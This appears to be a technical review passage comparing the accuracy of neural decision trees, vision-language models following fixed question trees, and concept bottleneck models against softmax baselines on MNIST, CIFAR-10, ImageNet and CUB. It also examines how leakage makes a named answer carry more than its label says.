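The accuracy of a competing method depends partly on how much effort researchers put into training it. Wan and colleagues trained the soft trees of *Deep Neural Decision Forests* on a ResNet-18 and got 44.56% on TinyImageNet, 19.6 points below softmax. Alaniz and colleagues trained a single soft tree of the same design on ImageNet, which has five times as many classes, and got within 0.4 points of softmax. They started from a pretrained ResNet-152, which may explain the difference, but a gap this large is a reason to be careful with any accuracy that researchers report for a competing method.

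### The published results

| Model | Year | Dataset | Image network | Inference | Accuracy | Softmax baseline | Points below baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frosst and Hinton, true labels | 2017 | MNIST | none | soft, most probable leaf | 94.45% | 99.21% | 4.76 |
| Frosst and Hinton, blended targets | 2017 | MNIST | none | soft, most probable leaf | 96.76% | 99.21% | 2.45 |
| Hehn and Hamprecht, ten leaves | 2017 | MNIST | small network at each node | hard | 98.2% | not reported | – |
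| IOC | 2020 | MNIST | simple convolutional network | hard | 99.06% | 99.28% | 0.22 |
| IOC | 2020 | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | hard | 93.12% | 93.02% | −0.10 |
| RDTC | 2021 | CIFAR-10 | ResNet | hard | 93.1% | 93.3% | 0.2 |
| Neural-backed tree | 2020 | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | soft | 94.82% | 94.97% | 0.15 |
| Neural-backed tree | 2020 | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | hard | 94.50% | 94.97% | 0.47 |
| Neural-backed tree | 2020 | CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | soft or hard | 97.55% | 97.62% | 0.07 |
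| IOC | 2020 | ImageNet | ResNet-152 | hard | 60.77% | 73.01% | 12.24 |
| RDTC | 2021 | ImageNet | ResNet-152 | hard | 72.8% | 73.0% | 0.2 |
| Neural-backed tree | 2020 | ImageNet | EfficientNet | not stated | 76.60% | 77.23% | 0.63 |

Only the IOC and RDTC rows come close to meeting all the requirements. Their papers use hard splits, average over five runs, and report a plain tree on the same features, although RDTC's CIFAR-10 result is reported without a spread or a plain tree. The rows for neural-backed trees compare a network trained with the tree term to one trained without it. The difference in training probably matters little on CIFAR-10. When Wan and colleagues rebuilt the tree during training, the softmax layer of a ResNet-18 scored between 94.84% and 94.97% with the tree term, compared with 94.97% without it.

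### MNIST: a small loss that is probably real

IOC misclassified 94 of 10,000 test images and its softmax baseline misclassified 72. IOC therefore made 31% more errors, a difference of 0.22 percentage points in accuracy. IOC's standard deviation between runs was 0.10 points, or 10 images, so the gap is about five times the standard error of its five-run average. Alaniz and Akata give no spread for the softmax baseline.

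The test set is also a sample, and a different 10,000 digits would give slightly different counts. The more errors the two classifiers share, the less likely it is that chance explains the difference between them. If they share 60, IOC makes 34 errors that the softmax baseline doesn't, and the baseline makes 12 that IOC doesn't. Two equally accurate classifiers would differ by 22 or more errors well under 1% of the time in that case, and about 9% of the time if they shared none. The paper does not report the overlap, but it is probably large because both classifiers use the same frozen features, so the small loss is likely to be real.

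A plain tree on those features scored 93.08%, which is 692 errors. IOC made 598 fewer errors with the same features, possibly because a small two-layer network computes each of its answers from all of them, while each node of the plain tree tests only one. With at most four questions, IOC has almost no chance to recover from a wrong answer. By the earlier calculation for independent errors, about 99.7% of its answers must be correct to reach 99.06% accuracy overall.

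Frosst and Hinton's larger accuracy losses have another cause. Their trees test raw pixels, so comparing them with a convolutional network combines the effects of removing the feature-extracting layers and replacing softmax with a tree. Frosst and Hinton do not report the matching control, a softmax layer applied directly to the pixels.

Other results suggest that the image network matters a lot even for digits. Lin and Fukuyama (2026), in *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis*, trained a plain decision tree on the raw pixels of 20,000 MNIST images. It classified 80% of 5,000 test images correctly, compared with 98% for a convolutional network. The plain tree trained on Alaniz and Akata's features scored 13 points higher than the one trained on pixels, although part of that gain may come from nearly three times as many training images.

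Hehn and Hamprecht's result of 98.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, is lower than IOC's but more informative in one respect, because the accuracy comes from the sequence of decisions itself. Their tree has ten leaves and therefore nine splits, each with its own small convolutional network of about 5,400 weights and a single output, so no shared network learns to separate all ten digits before the first decision. They call the experiment preliminary and give no softmax baseline. An ordinary network with the same total of about 49,000 weights would be a suitable baseline.

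### CIFAR-10: the image network does nearly all the work

On CIFAR-10, the differences from softmax are a few images in a thousand. Out of 10,000 test images, IOC got 10 more right than its softmax baseline, and RDTC got 20 fewer. IOC's standard deviation between runs was 32 images, so neither difference is distinguishable from zero. The neural-backed tree got 7 fewer right with a WideResNet, 15 fewer with a ResNet-18 and soft inference, and 47 fewer with a ResNet-18 and hard inference. Only the last of these exceeds IOC's standard deviation, and Wan and colleagues don't report how much the tree's results varied between runs.

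On the same frozen features as IOC, the plain tree scored 92.46%, with a standard deviation of 0.18 points. Guessing would give 10%, so the plain tree achieves 99.3% of the softmax baseline's advantage over guessing. Learning the questions adds only 66 correct images in 10,000. Nearly all of the accuracy therefore comes from the image network, which had learned the ten classes beforehand, rather than from the binary decisions. A path that merely encoded an already recognised class would score just as well.

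Ten classes are also too few to distinguish good tree methods from bad ones. Wan and colleagues compared several trees on a ResNet-18. One takes its groups of classes from WordNet, and another comes from OC1, an older algorithm whose nodes test weighted sums of features:

| Classifier | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100) | TinyImageNet (200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 94.97% | 75.92% | 64.13% |
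| Neural-backed tree, soft | 94.82% | 77.09% | 64.23% |
| Tree with WordNet groups | 94.37% | 74.08% | 60.26% |
| OC1 | 94.33% | 38.67% | 15.63% |
| Plain tree | 93.97% | 64.45% | 52.09% |

On CIFAR-10, all four trees are within one point of the softmax baseline. OC1 is nearly as accurate there as the tree with WordNet groups and more accurate than the plain tree, but with 200 classes it gets fewer than one image in six right. A model that matches softmax on CIFAR-10 may therefore fail badly on a harder dataset.

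### ImageNet: from a loss of 12 points to almost none

IOC's 60.77% on ImageNet was only 5.6 points better than the plain tree's 55.21%. RDTC reached 72.8%, compared with 73.0% for its softmax baseline, and both had a standard deviation of 0.1 points over five runs. The 0.2-point difference, about 100 of the 50,000 validation images, is larger than the run-to-run noise would suggest, so RDTC probably loses a little accuracy. The single soft tree that Alaniz and colleagues trained for comparison scored 72.6%, so hard splits did not put RDTC at a disadvantage.

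Most of the improvement over IOC seems to come from the explicit memory. Without it, RDTC scored 60.8% in the memory comparison described earlier, almost exactly IOC's result. The spread between runs also fell from 3.58 points for IOC to 0.1 for RDTC, as one would expect if IOC lost some answers during the sequence, and different ones in each run.

This comparison may not isolate the effect of the memory. The ImageNet results for the softmax baseline and the plain tree are the same in both versions of the paper, apart from rounding, so the 60.8% may be IOC's old result rather than a new experiment with only the memory removed. If so, other changes between the versions, such as training the image network together with the tree and removing the noise from the answers, could explain part of the gain. On CUB, where the baselines did change between versions, adding the explicit memory to the LSTM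 raised accuracy by about 5 points.

RDTC's softmax baseline is also low. Wan and colleagues list ResNet-152 at 78.31%, which is 5.3 points above the version Alaniz and colleagues used, and the RDTC paper does not explain the difference. The comparison is fair because RDTC and its baseline share the weaker network. But it doesn't show whether RDTC would also keep up with a network at 78%, whose additional correct answers may depend on finer distinctions between similar classes.

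On ImageNet, the neural-backed tree was 0.50 points more accurate than softmax with a ResNet-18, where softmax reached only 60.76%, and 0.63 points less accurate with the EfficientNet, where softmax reached 77.23%. Two networks are too few to establish a trend, and the gain may come from the extra loss term, as it mostly did on CIFAR-100.

Wan and colleagues probably measured the loss of 0.63 points, or about 315 validation images, with soft inference. They present soft inference as their standard method but do not say which kind they used on ImageNet. With a ResNet-18, hard inference was 0.47 points below the softmax baseline on CIFAR-10, 1.63 on CIFAR-100 and 2.53 on TinyImageNet. ImageNet has five times as many classes as TinyImageNet and longer paths, so following the hard decisions there would probably give an accuracy several points below the published 76.60%. RDTC's 72.8% is also below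 76.60%, but it is the accuracy of the path that the reader sees.

### Newer networks and newer trees

All the softmax baselines in the main table date from 2021 or earlier. A brief search found no comparison from 2025 or 2026, on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, between a softmax network and a classifier with freely learned features and hard splits. The loss of accuracy with a current image network is therefore unknown. It could be smaller, because a better network may separate the classes more cleanly, or larger, because there is more accuracy to lose.

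Recent trees for images mostly use questions that people can understand. *MYOPIA* tested three vision-language models, including GPT-4o, on fixed trees for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two other datasets. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, following the tree was less accurate than asking the model directly for the label. People had checked the questions, and the models could not adapt the questions to what they recognise well, so the result does not carry over to freely learned features. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) also uses named concepts, and lets the tree pass some images to an ordinary black-box network.

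## Accuracy when every question must have a readable meaning

When its features need no readable meaning, RDTC stays within 0.2 points of its softmax baseline's accuracy on ImageNet. When the questions must be readable, the loss of accuracy depends mainly on whether the classifier has learned to answer them on similar pictures, even though only a few of the possible ways to divide the classes have a name. The best classifiers trained this way lose about one point, while general-purpose models that answer a fixed set of questions without such training lose between 4 and 65.

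### Trained trees on CUB and AWA2

Alaniz and colleagues built all of the following classifiers on a ResNet-152 and averaged each accuracy over five runs:

| Classifier | Decides on | AWA2 | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | image features | 98.2% | 79.0% |
| Linear layer on predicted attributes | named features | 98.3% | 77.3% |
| RDTC | free features | 98.0% | 78.1% |
| aRDTC | named features | 98.1% | 77.9% |
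| Plain tree on image features | image features | 92.3% | 43.5% |
| Plain tree on predicted attributes | named features | 97.9% | 70.6% |

aRDTC loses 0.1 points of accuracy on AWA2 and 1.1 points on CUB. Most of the loss on CUB comes from the yes-or-no format, since RDTC already loses 0.9 points there with features that don't need names. Naming the features adds 0.2 points to the loss, which is well within the noise, because aRDTC's accuracy on CUB had a standard deviation of 0.6 points between runs.

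The plain tree's accuracy on CUB rose from 43.5% with raw image features to 70.6% with named, predicted attributes. A plain tree tests one number at a time, and a predicted attribute is probably more useful for this than a raw feature because it combines all the image features.

AWA2 is too easy to show much difference between these methods. Even the plain tree on predicted attributes comes within 0.3 points of the softmax baseline, and it was similarly close on CIFAR-10. CUB is a more informative test. A single question can still decide the label there. For example, a photo of a green kingfisher in flight followed the usual path for its species through four decisions. The bird's black wings were not visible, so the fifth answer was "no black wings", and aRDTC labelled it a belted kingfisher.

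XOC, the 2020 predecessor of aRDTC, was far less accurate. Alaniz and Akata report that it reached only 44.68% on CUB, with a standard deviation of 6.15 points. This was 35.4 points below its softmax baseline of 80.12%. IOC, the version with free features, reached 70.55%, so naming the features lowered accuracy by 25.9 points.

The explicit memory explains only part of aRDTC's improvement over XOC on CUB, because aRDTC scored 69.1% without it, about 24 points more than XOC. The predicted attributes had probably also become much more reliable. A plain tree that used them, with no recurrent network, improved from 4.87% to 70.6% accuracy between the two versions. XOC's answers on CUB matched the annotated attributes only 72.94% of the time, compared with 96.16% on AWA2, where its accuracy was 89.78%.

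The image features also changed. A plain tree that used them directly improved from 19.33% to 43.5%, although the softmax baseline fell slightly. Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained their own network to predict the CUB attributes. A plain tree using its predictions reached 68.80%, close to the later figure, so poorly trained attribute predictors probably explain the 4.87% and much of XOC's loss.

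### How much weight the names need

Alaniz and colleagues tested how much accuracy aRDTC loses when its questions are tied to named attributes. They trained it on both datasets with values of λ, the weight of the attribute term in the loss, from 0.01 to 0.99. At 0.01 the class term counts 99 times as much as the attribute term, and at 0.99 the ratio is reversed. They measured how often the label was right and how often the answers matched the attributes.

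Label accuracy fell only slightly as λ approached 1. Answer accuracy, which covers only the questions the tree asks, was already high at λ = 0.2 and rose only slightly at higher values of λ. Alaniz and colleagues conclude that the exact value of λ hardly matters as long as it is at least 0.2.

The attribute and classification terms rarely conflict, because each species has one fixed correct answer to every attribute question. This may explain why the trade-off is not steeper. A scarlet tanager counts as having black wings even in a photograph where its wings are not black. The answer "black wings" satisfies the attribute term and helps the class module separate the bird from a summer tanager, which looks the same except for its red wings. If the attribute labels described individual photographs, the two terms would conflict for such a bird, and a high λ might reduce accuracy more.

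### Image patches and lists of questions

ProtoTree's questions have no names, but a reader can look at the image patch each one tests for. On CUB, a single tree is more accurate than ProtoPNet and uses about a tenth as many prototypes, and Nauta and colleagues describe the accuracy of five trees together as competitive. Classifying a bird takes 8.3 questions on average with a single tree and about 41 with five. ProtoTree's accuracy on CUB is not directly comparable with aRDTC's, because ProtoTree's image network was pretrained on iNaturalist, which is better preparation for classifying birds than ImageNet.

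Information pursuit reached 76.73% on CUB with 14.7 questions on average. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also report what happens at each step between an ordinary network and their classifier:

| Classifier on CUB | Information it uses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | the whole image | 82.70% |
| Neural network on the answers | all 312 answers | 76.30% |
| Their probability model | all 312 answers | 76.80% |
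| Information pursuit | 14.7 answers on average | 76.73% |
| Plain tree | answers on one path | 68.80% |

Accuracy falls by 6.0 points in total, and nearly all of that drop comes from replacing the image with 312 answers. Stopping after about 15 questions accounts for less than 0.1 points. The image network may get some answers wrong, and some species may differ in ways the list does not cover. Asking more of the same questions would not help much with either problem, but a better list or a more accurate network might.

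On MNIST, where each question reveals a patch of nine black-or-white pixels, most of the loss in accuracy comes from stopping early. The probability model scores 99.05% with every patch and 96.78% with the 5.2 patches that information pursuit uses on average. The best ordinary network cited for comparison scores 99.83%, so restricting the model to black-or-white patches lowers accuracy by less than a percentage point.

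On CUB, information pursuit reaches 76.7% accuracy and aRDTC reaches 77.9%, a difference of 1.2 points. Information pursuit falls further below its baseline, by 6.0 points compared with 1.1 for aRDTC, mostly because its baseline is higher, at 82.7% compared with 79.0%.

### Vision-language models on a fixed tree

A vision-language model takes a picture and a written question and produces a written answer, so it can try to answer any named question without attribute labels or training on the dataset. *MYOPIA* compares two ways of using such a model as a classifier. In the zero-shot version, the model receives the picture and a list of all the classes, and picks a class. In the tree version, it answers one question at a time, and each answer determines the next question. The zero-shot version is the baseline here, in place of a softmax classifier.

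The researchers tested GPT-4o, Qwen-VL Max and LLaMA-3.2 11B Vision. Besides MNIST and CIFAR-10, they used GTSRB, which covers 43 kinds of German traffic sign, and MSCOCO, which covers everyday objects and for which the tree has 90 categories. Each test set contained between 850 and 1,000 images.

A language model drafted the trees. For every node, it generated several questions and scored them on clarity, whether a picture could show the answer, and how evenly they divided the classes. A person then reviewed and corrected each tree. Nearly all the questions have two answers, though a few in the traffic sign tree have up to eight.

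| Dataset | Model | Zero-shot | Tree | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | GPT-4o | 91.5% | 34.6% | 56.9 |
| MNIST | Qwen-VL Max | 94.4% | 29.3% | 65.1 |
| MNIST | LLaMA-3.2 | 59.3% | 7.7% | 51.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | GPT-4o | 87.9% | 76.0% | 11.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Qwen-VL Max | 77.6% | 56.6% | 21.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | LLaMA-3.2 | 36.7% | 16.4% | 20.3 |
| GTSRB | GPT-4o | 71.1% | 57.7% | 13.4 |
| GTSRB | Qwen-VL Max | 47.1% | 24.6% | 22.4 |
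| GTSRB | LLaMA-3.2 | 37.1% | 33.2% | 3.9 |
| MSCOCO | GPT-4o | 72.8% | 46.7% | 26.1 |
| MSCOCO | Qwen-VL Max | 74.8% | 39.7% | 35.2 |
| MSCOCO | LLaMA-3.2 | 23.8% | 3.7% | 20.1 |

The tree is less accurate in all 12 comparisons, and the differences are too large to be explained by which images were sampled. LLaMA's 7.7% accuracy on MNIST is below the 10% expected from guessing, which is possible because unreadable answers count as errors.

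The results for traffic signs (GTSRB) are less certain than the others because they depend on how the zero-shot prompt is worded. The researchers tried up to ten wordings on GTSRB and CIFAR-10, and the one used in the table gave all three models their highest accuracy on GTSRB. Averaged over the wordings, LLaMA's zero-shot accuracy on GTSRB is 16.6%, half its accuracy with the tree, and GPT-4o's zero-shot advantage over the tree shrinks to 2 points. On CIFAR-10, average zero-shot accuracy is still higher than the tree's for every model. Each tree question had only one wording, so rephrasing the questions might improve the tree's accuracy too.

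Adding class descriptions and a caption of the picture to both kinds of prompt also helped the tree in some cases. With these additions, the tree beat the zero-shot version on GTSRB with GPT-4o (65.0% against 63.6%) and Qwen-VL (52.3% against 49.0%). It lost the other ten comparisons, and GPT-4o did better with the plain zero-shot prompt than with either expanded prompt. The descriptions may also weaken the explanation, since a model given descriptions of every sign could identify the sign first and then choose answers to match.

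### Three causes of the loss

One cause is that the models cannot always answer the questions from the picture. *MYOPIA* measures this by asking each question on the correct path twice, once with only the name of the class and once with only the picture. Across the four datasets, GPT-4o answered 88.2% correctly from the name and 78.8% from the picture. LLaMA answered all the CIFAR-10 questions correctly from the name, but only 57.7% from the picture.

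On MNIST, even when given the name of the digit, GPT-4o gave the expected answer only 80.0% of the time, and Qwen-VL only 51.6%. From the picture, they did so 63.2% and 24.0% of the time. The tree's first question is how many loops the digit has, and a handwritten 4 may have one or none. A question like this is difficult for any model, so the low accuracy on MNIST is partly a result of describing digits in words.

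An earlier study by an overlapping team, *Decomposing Visual Classification* (Elmansoury, Mesabah and colleagues, 2025), found that GPT-4o answered 98.2% of the questions about traffic signs correctly from the signs' names, with no mistakes for 39 of the 43 signs. The study concluded that the tree suited the task well. In the later study, *MYOPIA*, the figure is 79.6%, with no mistakes for only 17 signs. Both trees have 65 nodes but their reported depths differ, so the questions may have changed. The scoring or the version of GPT-4o may also have changed. Most of the lowest-scoring signs in *MYOPIA* show arrows, and their names do not fully specify their appearance.

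Elmansoury and colleagues also print part of their CIFAR-10 tree, which contains a problem that a more accurate model would not solve. The tree classifies an animal with hooves as a deer if antlers are visible and as a horse if they are not. A female deer normally has no antlers, so a model that answers the antler question correctly will classify her as a horse. If the later tree still contains this question, the correct answer counts there as a failure to read the picture.

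Another cause is that the tree cannot undo an early error. On GTSRB, the three models together chose the right branch 86.7% of the time at the first question, 75.3% at the second and 76.3% at the third. At these rates, only about half of the signs that need three questions would get past all three. However, the errors are not fully independent. On CIFAR-10, GPT-4o answered 89.7% of the questions correctly from the picture. With independent errors and about 3.4 questions per image, its accuracy would be 69%, but it reached 76.0%, probably because several errors often fell on the same picture.

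A method without a sequence of questions also lost accuracy, so irreversible decisions may not fully explain the loss. This method uses CLIP to compare the picture with the class names, and also considers the groups of classes below the root of the tree. It scored 79.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 89.0% for CLIP without the groups. On GTSRB, the groups made almost no difference.

The remaining cause is a technical problem with reading the models' answers. A program searches the model's output for one of the permitted answers and abandons the path if it finds none. This happened for 10.8% of the images on CIFAR-10 and up to 22.0% on MSCOCO. Most of these cases came from LLaMA, often because it answered a yes-or-no question with a full negative sentence. A more lenient program raised the average tree accuracy of the three models from 49.7% to 53.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 23.9% to 28.6% on MNIST.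 This closed about a fifth of the gap to zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-10 and about a twelfth on MNIST.

The design of the trees probably affects accuracy too. Questions that divided the remaining classes fairly evenly had an average accuracy of 81.6%, compared with 88.2% for lopsided ones. Even splits make paths short, and shorter paths may require harder questions. The relationship is weak and comes from only four trees, but it suggests that choosing questions for balance alone is a mistake.

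GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.2 date from 2024, and several generations of models have followed, so these losses are not estimates for current models. A small improvement per question would make a large difference. If a model answered 98% of the CIFAR-10 questions as the tree requires, the same calculation would give 93% instead of 69%. However, some of the answers the tree requires are false, and the model would have to give them too, for example by saying that female deer have antlers.

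### Why training makes such a difference

No one has compared the two kinds of classifier on the same pictures. *MYOPIA* generated a tree for 20 of the CUB species to test its procedure, but did not use the tree to classify any images. Any explanation of the difference between aRDTC and the untrained trees must therefore rely on their designs and on indirect evidence.

A trained classifier can avoid questions it answers badly, and the attribute term encourages aRDTC to do so. In the fixed MNIST tree, however, every path starts with the question about loops, even if the model counts them poorly. The trained tree also has more questions than it needs, which helps it recover from an early mistake.

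Like aRDTC, the plain trees use trained answers, but CART chooses the questions after training, and each path depends on every answer being right. On CUB, aRDTC is 7.3 points more accurate than its plain tree. Information pursuit is 7.9 points more accurate than its own plain tree with the same answers, because its probability model accounts for the network's typical errors. Much of aRDTC's advantage over a plain tree may therefore come from choosing and combining the answers well.

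Nahiduzzaman and colleagues compared interpretable classifiers on five medical datasets. IUAV-IP, the version of information pursuit that can avoid unreliable questions separately for each image, was the most accurate of them on four of the datasets.

Training also adapts aRDTC's answers to the classes, as with the Baltimore oriole's black crown. If a dataset listed antlers as an attribute of all deer, aRDTC would learn to answer "antlers" for the female deer too. The label would be right, but the path would contain a false statement about the photograph. The vision-language model has had no such training, so its answers can be correct for the photograph and still lead to the wrong label. Some of aRDTC's accuracy may therefore depend on leakage, and comparing accuracies alone cannot show how much.

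## Testing whether an answer means what its label says

Leakage is information about the class that an answer carries beyond what its name says. In the extreme case, the answers carry nothing else, as with the network described earlier that numbers the ImageNet categories. On CIFAR-10, such a network would pick the most probable class, look up its number, from 0 for airplane to 9 for truck, and send the number to the tree as four binary digits:

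| Answer | Classes that get a "yes" |
|---|---|
| First (worth 8) | ship, truck |
| Second (worth 4) | deer, dog, frog, horse |
| Third (worth 2) | bird, cat, frog, horse |
| Fourth (worth 1) | automobile, cat, dog, horse, truck |

A photograph of a dog gets the answers "no, yes, no, yes", which are 0101 in binary, or 5, and the tree follows these four hard splits to the leaf "dog". The tree repeats the class the network has already chosen, including its mistakes, so it is exactly as accurate as softmax and its path reveals only the label. The fourth answer groups dogs with automobiles, and nothing in the photographs corresponds to that group.

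If the ten classes are equally common and the network always recognises them, RDTC's loss depends on how many classes each answer separates, but not on which ones. All 3,628,800 ways to assign the ten classes to these ten codes therefore have the same loss. This argument is about what the training objective permits and is not a finding about RDTC or any other trained model.

### Do free features carry more than the class?

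RDTC's first split on CIFAR-10 separates animals from vehicles. Only one of the 210 ways to pick four of the ten classes gives exactly the four vehicles, so an arbitrary numbering would rarely produce this split. However, a class code grouped by similarity would produce it too, and such a code gives a lower loss than an arbitrary one as soon as the network makes mistakes.

Suppose there are eight equally common classes and three answers, and the network's only mistakes are that it takes one dog in ten for a cat and one cat in ten for a dog. In a grouped code, cats and dogs share the first two answers and differ in the third. In a scattered code, they already differ in the first. If the class module has learned how often these mistakes happen, the loss for a dog, averaged over the three answers, is:

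| | Dog recognised as a dog | Dog taken for a cat | Average over all dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped code | 0.73 | 1.46 | 0.80 |
| Scattered code | 0.80 | 3.00 | 1.02 |

With the grouped code, a classifier that mistakes a dog for a cat still gives two correct answers before the wrong one. Training can therefore favour keeping easily confused classes together, even if the answers encode only the recognised class. We would expect the split between animals and vehicles whether or not the answers encode anything more.

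The unseen-class test looks like better evidence, since a number assigned to "tiger" should not help classify an animal that has no number. Alaniz and Akata described each class by a list of feature values. A matching method learned from the training classes how pictures relate to these lists, then assigned each new picture to the unseen class whose list fitted best. On AWA2, free features did much better than word vectors, though not as well as human attributes. On aPY, which has 32 classes of animals and objects, the three were much closer, at 36.0% for free features, 34.6% for word vectors and 38.0% for human attributes.

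But an arbitrary class code could also pass this test. Suppose the training classes include dolphins, with the code 0101, and otters, with the code 0011, but no seals. If the network classifies 70% of seal photographs as dolphins and 30% as otters, the average code for seals is (0, 0.7, 0.3, 1). A new photograph of a seal will again look partly like a dolphin and partly like an otter, so this average will probably fit it better than the average for some other unseen animal, and so help to identify it as a seal.

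This works because the lists for unseen classes are averages over photographs of those classes, apparently including the test photographs. Word vectors come from text alone, so they are at a disadvantage. A fairer control would put an arbitrary class code through the same procedure. If the code did as well as the free features, the result would not show whether the features have a meaning.

A more direct check is to group the test pictures by the class that a softmax layer on the same image network predicts, and see whether the answers vary within a group. In a pure class code they never do. If a free feature is "yes" for 60 of 100 pictures that the network classifies as dogs, it depends on something besides the predicted class, though that could be noise. Answers that stay the same within each group don't prove that a feature only encodes the class, because a visual feature such as "has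 wheels" may be "yes" for every truck.

### Agreement with human labels

Named features can be compared with human labels. Alaniz and Akata did this for XOC, the 2020 version with named features:

| Answers that match the attribute labels | AWA2 | aPY | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified images | 97.22% | 89.55% | 75.27% |
| Misclassified images | 83.95% | 74.39% | 71.52% |
| All images | 96.16% | 84.45% | 72.94% |

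They conclude that the model is faithful to its explanations, and that users can spot wrong predictions because the answers are more often flawed when the label is wrong.

The paper describes the comparison as per image, but the formula takes the correct answer from the image's class. A model that infers "stripes" from "tiger" is therefore marked correct for every tiger it recognises, even one mostly hidden behind a bush. The 97.22% result could come from a network that detects stripes or from one that recognises the tiger first and infers its attributes.

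The lower agreement on misclassified images doesn't distinguish the two either. In the white tiger example, tigers and lions share five of the six attributes on the path. A network that misclassified a tiger as a lion and sent the lion's attributes would match the tiger's labels on five of six answers, or 83%. The closeness to 83.95% is a coincidence, but the example shows that looking up attributes can produce a drop of this size. Agreement will almost inevitably drop on misclassified images in any tree that sorts classes by their attributes, because an image whose answers all match its class will normally reach the right leaf.

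The drop also wouldn't help users much on CUB, where it is less than 4 points. Users also check answers against the picture rather than a table of class attributes. Even the paper's own material is inconsistent about whether the white tiger has stripes. The text of the 2021 supplement says the model "wrongly predicts" that there are no stripes, while the caption says that the white tiger has none. Whichever is right, the path cannot show whether the network found no stripes or classified the animal as a lion and answered accordingly, because the six answers would be the same.

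### Why rounding does not stop leakage

Most research on leakage concerns concept bottleneck models, in which a network scores each named concept and a second part predicts the label from those scores. In effect, aRDTC is a concept bottleneck model whose second part is a tree. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) calls leakage the most fundamental drawback of this kind of training.

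Two studies from 2021 established that an answer may not mean what its label says. Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influence a score, and found that the score for a concept such as leg colour could depend on the whole bird. Mahinpei and colleagues showed that unrounded scores can carry extra information about the image's class. For example, if the score for "stripes" is typically 0.91 for tigers and 0.97 for zebras, a classifier can use the second decimal place to distinguish them, even though both animals have stripes.

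Havasi and colleagues (2022) addressed this by rounding the scores to 0 or 1, which a tree with hard splits does anyway. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, show that this isn't enough when the training labels are assigned per class. They trained linear classifiers, called probes, to predict the bird species from the concept scores. One model they tested was a concept embedding model, which also keeps a list of unnamed numbers for each concept.

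| Model | Training labels | Probe on unrounded scores | Probe on rounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | per class | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| Concept embedding | per class | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| Concept bottleneck | per image | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| Concept embedding | per image | 52.2% | 38.8% |

Rounding lowers accuracy by 5 to 13 points with per-image labels but hardly at all with per-class labels, because the pattern of per-class yeses and noes already identifies the species.

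The concept embedding model trained on per-class labels reached 76.9% with its own predictions, 7 percentage points more than the probe could recover from its scores. The difference comes from the unnamed numbers, which bypass the scores that a user sees. In aRDTC, the tree module receives only the answers, so the leakage has to be in the answers themselves.

If a yes-or-no answer matched the photograph every time, it would carry exactly the information in the named concept. It can carry extra information only by being false for some photographs, for example when the answer is "black wings" for a scarlet tanager whose wings are not black. This makes the extra information easier to look for.

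### Scoring answers against the photograph

The most obvious test is therefore to compare the answers with labels made for each photograph. CUB has such labels, from one online worker per picture. Saralajew and colleagues found that these labels agree with the per-class labels on only about 82% of image-concept pairs, and on about 84% when counting only the labels the workers were certain of. In nearly two thirds of the disagreements, the worker saw a feature that the class label marks as absent.

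A model whose answers exactly matched what the workers saw would therefore score about 82% against the per-class labels. A model that identified every species correctly and looked up its attributes would score 100%. The two models in the table score about 95%.

Saralajew and colleagues also found that 94.9% of the concept embedding model's answers matched the class labels and 81.2% matched the per-image labels. The two sets of labels differ on about 18% of pairs, and each answer on those pairs must match one label or the other. The 13.7-point difference therefore implies that the model's answers matched the class label on about 88% of those pairs. The same calculation gives 62% when the model is trained on per-image labels.

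Someone testing a tree could compute this share directly, using only the disputed pairs on each decision path. The workers' labels contain errors, such as tail colours recorded for birds whose tails are out of the picture, so some answers that match the class instead will be right. Several labels per photograph would make the test more reliable.

Per-image labels also give a rough idea of how much accuracy the named concepts can support. The best of several classifiers given only the workers' labels identified 37.5% of the birds, while aRDTC identified 77.9%. The comparison is loose because the first figure is based on 112 concepts, whereas aRDTC can choose from 312 attributes. The workers' errors also lower the first figure, and an image network may pick up differences of degree that a yes-or-no label leaves out. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat 37.5% as a reference point rather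 than an upper limit, but a gap of 40 points still needs an explanation.

### Hiding the evidence

Another test is to blur the part of the picture that a question is about. If the answer to "black wings" depends on the wings, blurring them should change the answer more often than blurring an equally large area elsewhere.

Saralajew and colleagues ran this test on two models trained with per-class labels. In the concept embedding model, blurring the relevant part lowered the score for the matching concept by 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, only 0.017 more than blurring a random area did. Yet the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases, and someone watching the scores would have had little idea why.

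They built the other model so that each concept score comes from a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels in a 224-by-224 picture. On its scale from −1 to 1, blurring the relevant part lowered the score by 0.437 on average, which was 0.355 more than blurring a random area. Blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755, while blurring other parts lowered the scores of their concepts by only 0.135.

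The reason becomes clear from where the scores peak. The table shows how often the patch with the highest score was within about 34 pixels of the part that the concept names:

| Part named by the concept | Per-class training labels | Per-image training labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With per-class labels, the model often uses the head, which is the best guide to the species, to answer questions about wings and bodies. Every picture of a species has the same labels, so nothing in training discourages this. Per-image labels reduce the problem, but hardly at all for tails and legs.

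The size of the patch also determines how much class information gets into the scores:

| What each score depends on | Concept accuracy, per-class labels | Species accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the picture (ResNet-50) | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

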